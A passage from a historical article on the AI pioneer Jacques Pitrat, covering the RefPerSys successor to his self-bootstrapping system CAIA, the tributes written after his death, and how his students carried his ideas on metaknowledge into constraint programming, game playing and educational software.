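| | CAIA | RefPerSys |
|---|---|---|
| Program code | C, all generated by CAIA | C++, mostly written by hand so far |
| Stored knowledge | undocumented binary files | text files |
| Outside software | a C compiler and an operating system | many existing libraries |
| Use of several processor cores | no provision | part of the design |
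| Access to the code | private for decades, then released | public by March 2020 |

Text files matter because a self-generating program can damage itself. If a faulty rule produces a faulty code generator, the system may be unable to produce a corrected version. With text files, programmers can use standard tools to record every change, find the fault and restore an earlier state.

RefPerSys is also meant to divide its work into "tasklets", small jobs that each take a few milliseconds. Tasklets wait in high, normal and low priority queues. Several workers run at once, each taking the next tasklet from the highest priority queue that is not empty. A tasklet can add or remove other tasklets. Each step of reasoning with a rule would be one tasklet, so the system could change its plans between steps.

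Much of RefPerSys was still only planned in 2021. It had more than 22,000 lines of hand-written C++ but no applications or funding, and its developers had not yet defined a notation for its rules. They proposed applications in health care, mathematics teaching and the study of old texts, and argued that it would take at least two applications in different fields to show that the system was general. They expected the remaining work to take several years of full-time effort.

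The project has stayed active since then. In November 2024 the team abandoned an attempt to rewrite the system in C and concentrated on the C++ version. Starynkevitch built version 0.6 on 2 December 2025, and in March 2026 the team moved the code for a separate graphical interface into the main project. By spring 2026 the RefPerSys repository held more than 6,500 recorded changes.

RefPerSys can save its contents when it stops, reload them when it starts, and accept typed commands. It also generates some of its C++ code, and the team hopes to generate most of it. The project's page gives no example of a problem that RefPerSys has solved. There is no packaged release, and the team warns readers not to expect a mature system in spring 2026 and is still seeking contributors and funding. After more than six years of public development, RefPerSys has not yet matched CAIA's ability to regenerate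 all its own code.

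## How was he remembered, and what did he pass on?

Pitrat died on 14 October 2019, aged 85. Most of those who then wrote about him were former students or colleagues, and they remembered him more as a pioneer and teacher than as the creator of CAIA. Their careers show which of his ideas spread independently of CAIA.

### The tributes

Tristan Cazenave, who did his thesis on the game of Go under Pitrat's supervision, wrote the tribute for the CNRS and then an English obituary, *Jacques Pitrat (1934-2019)* (2020), for a journal on computer games. In both he lists the fields of AI that Pitrat was among the first to explore, and gives CAIA two sentences, one on what it was and one on why Pitrat thought people needed AI's help to improve AI. He doesn't say what CAIA achieved, but he recalls that Pitrat named his chess program Robin, after his son, and dedicated his book on natural language to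 the first AI system able to understand it.

Yves Demazeau wrote the tribute to Pitrat in AFIA's bulletin. Baron and Grandbastien cite it, along with tributes by Cazenave and Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, when they describe Pitrat as an internationally recognised researcher with a passion for AI.

Ganascia had taken Pitrat's course, and Pitrat later chaired his thesis jury. In *Hommage à Jacques Pitrat*, written for the French computing society, Ganascia (2020) gives most attention to Pitrat's belief in a "Singularity", a point after which machines would be more intelligent than people. He distinguishes Pitrat from better-known believers such as Ray Kurzweil and Nick Bostrom because Pitrat set no dates, did not speculate about a world after humanity, and expected progress to depend on people learning to program machines correctly, not simply on faster hardware. Ganascia probably did not share Pitrat's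 belief, since he had published *Le Mythe de la Singularité* in 2017.

He declined to judge how fruitful Pitrat's research would be, because other people would first have to take it up. He was sure only that Pitrat had started AI research in France, and his word for "started" was *amorcer*, the French verb for bootstrapping.

AFIA held its tribute day on 6 March 2020 at Sorbonne University, and the 2022 special issue grew out of it. Apart from the introduction, the issue has thirteen contributions, three of which the editors group under CAIA. By the page numbers in the table of contents, those three fill 37 of 150 pages, about a quarter. That figure overstates how much of the three articles is about CAIA, since Porcheron's is largely about his own thesis, but Quinqueton also discusses CAIA elsewhere in the issue.

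Harsher opinions appear in the tributes only at second hand. Chein (2022), in *Jacques Pitrat, souvenirs, GR22 1972-1980*, recalls that many Paris mathematicians and computer scientists in the 1970s considered AI a scientific hoax. He also remembers mixed reactions to Pitrat's 1986 lecture in Montpellier. The city had paid for the conference because of its medical school, and many of the doctors there wanted programs that could help them immediately. Chein told them that if Pitrat succeeded in building a general system, it would need only a new module of knowledge for each medical application.

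In 1994 the American AI association, AAAI, elected Pitrat a Fellow. The citation, which Quinqueton reproduces, calls him a pioneer of AI in France and an "outstanding teacher and student leader", and praises his "many valuable contributions involving metaknowledge", but names none of his programs. Like the tributes written after his death, it was meant to honour him, so it leaves out any doubts, but it shows that his reputation as a teacher predates them.

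### Seventy theses

Pitrat gave the first AI course at the Paris Faculty of Sciences in 1967–68, when the rest of the degree covered subjects such as automata, formal grammars and logic. Grandbastien and Baron (2020), in *Jacques Pitrat Directeur de recherches, directeur d’équipes en IA*, list its topics as problem solving (including game programs) and theorem proving. Pitrat offered that first class two research projects, and both led to doctoral theses. One was Grandbastien's, on a program that solved trigonometric equations.

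He went on to supervise 70 theses by 63 people, seven of whom wrote two under the old French system of a shorter and a longer doctorate. Many of his students became university teachers in Caen, Le Mans, Lyon, Nancy and other French cities, and in Spain and Mexico.

Pitrat also helped AI survive as a university subject. Chein describes a campaign in the 1970s to stop Laurière from becoming a professor at Paris 6. Mathematicians and computer scientists decided on appointments together, and the computer scientists would probably have lost the post if they had disagreed among themselves. Pitrat normally ignored university politics, but he defended Laurière's work point by point until he convinced those who were undecided.

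Chein worked on graphs in the office next to theirs. His group used to compete with Laurière, setting special-purpose algorithms against ALICE. They won on some problems, but ALICE solved several others before they had written a line of code. Chein, who had never been Pitrat's student, later moved into AI and published his first article on it in 1986. He says that the AI research he helped to establish in Montpellier owes much to Laurière and Pitrat.

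Credit for constraint solving is harder to assign. Prade and Haton say that Laurière laid its foundations with ALICE in the mid-1970s. *Constraint Programming* (2024), which appeared in a later issue of *Revue Ouverte d'Intelligence Artificielle* honouring another French pioneer, Prolog's creator Alain Colmerauer, presents the field as one of his most remarkable and enduring contributions. Both accounts come from tributes, and both can be partly right, since ALICE was a general solver and Colmerauer's work on constraints grew out of logic programming. Pitrat contributed by supervising and defending Laurière, while the technical influence ran mainly from ALICE to Pitrat's system CAIA.

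### One definition, many uses

Nicolas Beldiceanu, who works on constraint programming in Nantes, gives the most precise account of what he took from Pitrat. He sat in on Pitrat's course in 1983–84 and later attended his monthly seminar, but was not his doctoral student. In *De l’influence de Jacques Pitrat sur mes recherches en programmation par contraintes*, Beldiceanu (2022) lists seven ideas he kept, including separating knowledge from its use, describing things explicitly, and building systems that generate part of their own code.

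He traces his interest in generating code to an exercise Pitrat set. Students had to describe the word forms of a language once, as declarative knowledge, and then write two programs that used the description. One recognised the form of a given word, and the other could also produce a word in a given form.

Beldiceanu did something similar for constraints. From 2000 he built a catalogue that describes what each constraint means, independently of any method of solving it. A simple entry is "alldifferent", which requires a set of unknowns to take different values. He gives eight uses for this one definition, among them:

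- checking a finished answer: 3, 5, 1 is acceptable and 1, 5, 1 is not;
- detecting that a problem is impossible, as when three unknowns must share the values 1 and 2;
- ruling out values: if two unknowns must be 1 or 2, a third that could be 1, 2 or 3 has to be 3;
- measuring how wrong an answer is: 2, 5, 2, 2, 5 needs at least three changes.

A program written only to check answers would contain the same definition, but nobody could easily reuse it for the other tasks.

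The approach also produced an alternative to a hand-written algorithm that other researchers had presented in 2002. That algorithm handled the constraint that one list of numbers must not come after another in dictionary order. Beldiceanu and his colleague Mats Carlsson replaced it with a two-state machine that compares the lists position by position and stays in the first state while the numbers are equal. At the first difference, the machine rejects the pair if the first list has the larger number. If the first list has the smaller number, it moves to the second state, where anything may follow. They translated these steps into ordinary constraints, which by Beldiceanu's account ruled out the same values as the earlier algorithm with equivalent performance.

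The catalogue later supplied the knowledge for Model Seeker, a program by Helmut Simonis that works backwards from a few solved examples to the constraints that could have produced them. Beldiceanu admits that part of his career went against Pitrat's teaching, since in the 1990s he worked on special algorithms for particular constraints. His debt to Pitrat is still unusually well documented, because he acknowledges it outside the tributes too. Beldiceanu (2025) says in *La mémoire retrouvée*, a talk in Uppsala about his work with Carlsson, that when deciding how to begin the catalogue he went back to "my classics, Laurière and Pitrat".

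### From chess to random games

Pitrat's influence on game research began with a 1968 paper on a program that received the rules of a game as data. Cazenave (2022) reprints the paper in *Jacques Pitrat, l’Intelligence Artificielle et les Jeux* and credits it with founding general game playing, the study of programs that can play many games without a separate design for each.

The user supplied one procedure that listed the legal moves and another that recognised a win. The program then worked out what each move depended on. In the paper's chess example, an enemy bishop threatens a piece two squares away on a diagonal. The capture requires the bishop and the piece to stay where they are and the square between them to be empty. To escape, the program needed to consider only moves that broke one of these conditions. The same reasoning worked for tic-tac-toe because nothing in it was specific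 to chess.

Barney Pell took up general game playing, the problem Pitrat had set, in the 1990s, and Michael Genesereth started competitions at Stanford in 2005. Cazenave and Jean Méhat won two of them with their program Ary. From 2007 until Cazenave wrote his article, every winner used a form of Monte Carlo search, which judges a move by playing out games, often at random, and looking at the results. Pitrat disliked such methods and called them "random Go".

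His methods did not always win within his own team either. At the 1999 colloquium on Berder, Cazenave gave groups of colleagues a simple program for philosopher's football, a board game, and asked them to improve it while observing how they came up with their ideas. Pitrat's group, named Kant, added rules of thumb for judging positions, including one from his 1968 paper that favours having many possible moves. Lucas and Hélène Giroire, as the group Plato, skipped judging positions and programmed a rule for choosing moves directly. Plato got the best results, and Kant did much worse.

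Cazenave's 1996 thesis developed another of Pitrat's ideas, learning from explanations. In the 1970s Pitrat had written a chess program that, after finding a winning combination, used the rules of chess to work out why it won and stored the reason as a general rule. Cazenave's system, Introspect, did the same for Go by observing its own reasoning. Because its new rules followed logically from the rules of Go, it could use them to discard irrelevant moves safely. Cazenave says in his slides for the tribute day, *Jacques Pitrat l'Intelligence Artificielle et les Jeux* (2020), that Steven Minton took up the chess work in 1984. He also links the chess work to explanation-based learning, a method that needs very few examples.

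Cazenave later applied bootstrapping to Monte Carlo search, a technique Pitrat disliked. The lowest level of his Nested Monte Carlo Search plays random moves to the end of the game. The next level tries each available move, lets the lowest level finish the game from there, plays the move that led to the best score, and repeats from the new position. Each higher level uses the one below it in the same way. Cazenave says that his first motivation was to use Monte Carlo search to improve Monte Carlo search, and that researchers have since applied the method to problems as different as coding theory and RNA design. This is a clear case of Pitrat's influence, although the search doesn't rewrite its own program as Pitrat wanted CAIA to do.

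The connection with AlphaGo is much weaker. Prade and Haton write that Introspect prefigured Google DeepMind's Go program, but add that AlphaGo takes an entirely different approach. Both programs improved through their own activity. In 1959, Arthur Samuel had already described a draughts program that learned by playing against itself, so this resemblance doesn't show that DeepMind owed anything to Pitrat.

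Pitrat's 1998 article on games arguably showed more foresight. After IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, he urged researchers to write general programs instead of more specialised ones. AlphaZero later learned Go, chess and shogi with a single algorithm and surpassed the specialised programs. He was right about generality, but AlphaZero achieved it with neural networks and search.

### Programs that explain themselves

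Several of Pitrat's students used metaknowledge to make a program's reasoning understandable to people. Suzanne Pinson's Credex (1987) helped bank analysts assess the risk of lending to a company. It combined several kinds of expertise and used metarules to control which rules it applied. In *Métaconnaissance et modèles cognitifs de jugement* (2022), Pinson describes declarative knowledge and metaknowledge as the basis of many theses that Pitrat supervised. According to Baron and Grandbastien, she still considers the approach viable, particularly for systems that must explain their conclusions. Dominique Pastre's theorem prover Muscadet (1984) similarly separated knowledge about mathematical theories from metaknowledge about methods of proof.

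Nathalie Guin applied the idea to education in her 1997 thesis, which studied how to teach methods for solving problems such as school arithmetic or counting problems. A pupil using such a method first classifies the problem, then applies the technique for that class. *Métaconnaissances et recherches en EIAH* (Guin, 2022) points out that knowing how to classify a problem is metaknowledge, because it concerns the problem's statement and is used before any solving. Her system therefore stored separate knowledge for restating a problem, classifying it, and solving each class. It could then show pupils how to choose a technique as well as how to carry it out.

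She supports this design with an American example independent of Pitrat's work. William Clancey built a tutoring program, GUIDON, on top of the medical expert system MYCIN. Students found its explanations inadequate because MYCIN's reasoning strategy was hidden in the program. Clancey then designed NEOMYCIN, a new version that made the strategy explicit. Pitrat went further and asked for "meta-explanation", which shows how someone could have found a solution, whereas an ordinary explanation justifies it. To give a meta-explanation, a system must record why it made each attempt, including the failed ones.

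Guin speaks of Pitrat's "children" and "grandchildren" in educational computing. One of the "children", Maria Felisa Verdejo, led a research team in Madrid and founded the Spanish AI society. One of the "grandchildren", Gilbert Paquette, wrote a thesis on metaknowledge in learning environments under Martial Vivet and founded a laboratory in Canada in 1992. Guin taught metaknowledge from Pitrat's 1990 book in her course at Lyon, and was pleasantly surprised when Marie Lefevre, who took over the course, kept that part.

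### A pioneer of the artificial scientist?

Lefevre's teaching pages also hold *Compte rendu*, an unsigned 2025 summary of a presentation and debate that includes Pitrat in the history of artificial scientists. *Compte rendu* names him as a pioneer of the symbolic approach, with CAIA as its example, and notes that CAIA depended on people to state problems formally and had difficulty reformulating them itself. It changes some details, calling the solver "Alice" and describing it as generating hypotheses, whereas MALICE solved constraint problems.

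The document shows that students still learn about CAIA, but on a course that Pitrat's own student once taught. Showing that Pitrat influenced the people who build today's AI research systems would require other evidence, such as a developer naming an idea taken from him, as Cazenave and Beldiceanu do.

The idea that a program can help to make its successor has already worked in games. Cazenave points out that AlphaZero and other leading game programs improve on their older versions by learning from games they play against themselves. But people designed the learning method, and it improved only the programs' play, whereas Pitrat wanted CAIA to take over the design as well.

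In a 1995 article that Porcheron quotes, Pitrat wrote that progress would be slow at first and that each advance would then speed up the next, until AI did most of the work of building itself. Game programs don't test this prediction. His other claim, that human intelligence alone would not be enough, also remains unproven, since people developed the first capable language models without an artificial researcher's help.

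Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, whose knowledge nobody wrote down as rules. Prade and Haton found a 1962 article in which Pitrat called machines built as networks, in imitation of the brain, the most promising. But by 1979, when he replied to the AI critic Hubert Dreyfus, he had settled on metaknowledge instead. He agreed with Dreyfus that the approaches of the time would fail. He argued that experts cannot list what they know because much of it is unconscious, so programs would have to discover knowledge for themselves. Trained networks support that argument, but they learn without the explicit "knowledge for finding knowledge" that he thought programs would need.

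They also lack the main advantage of his approach. A user could ask CAIA for its rules, but a network's knowledge is spread over a huge number of numerical values that are hard to interpret. Guin considers this a serious problem in teaching, where a program must not give a pupil wrong information and a teacher needs to understand its advice. Quinqueton conceded in 2022 that deep learning dominated AI, but hoped that the move away from explicit knowledge was a temporary effect of the demand for quick results. Later developments have given little support to that hope.

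Many researchers already combine neural and symbolic methods, and Porcheron proposes a programme that would do so specifically to bootstrap AI. Symbolic systems, including the one in his thesis, have improved their own performance by analysing their rules, but Pitrat always stressed how hard it was to find the minimum metaknowledge needed to start continuous self-improvement. AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, overcame a similar obstacle in one narrow field. It began with only the rules of Go and became the world's best player by playing against itself.

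He doesn't say how to divide the work. A trained model might propose new rules, for example, while a symbolic system tested them, recorded the reasons and used the successful ones to improve the next round of training. Go also made self-improvement unusually easy to measure, because every game ends with a winner. A program that does AI research has no such measure, and Pitrat had already met this difficulty with CAIA.
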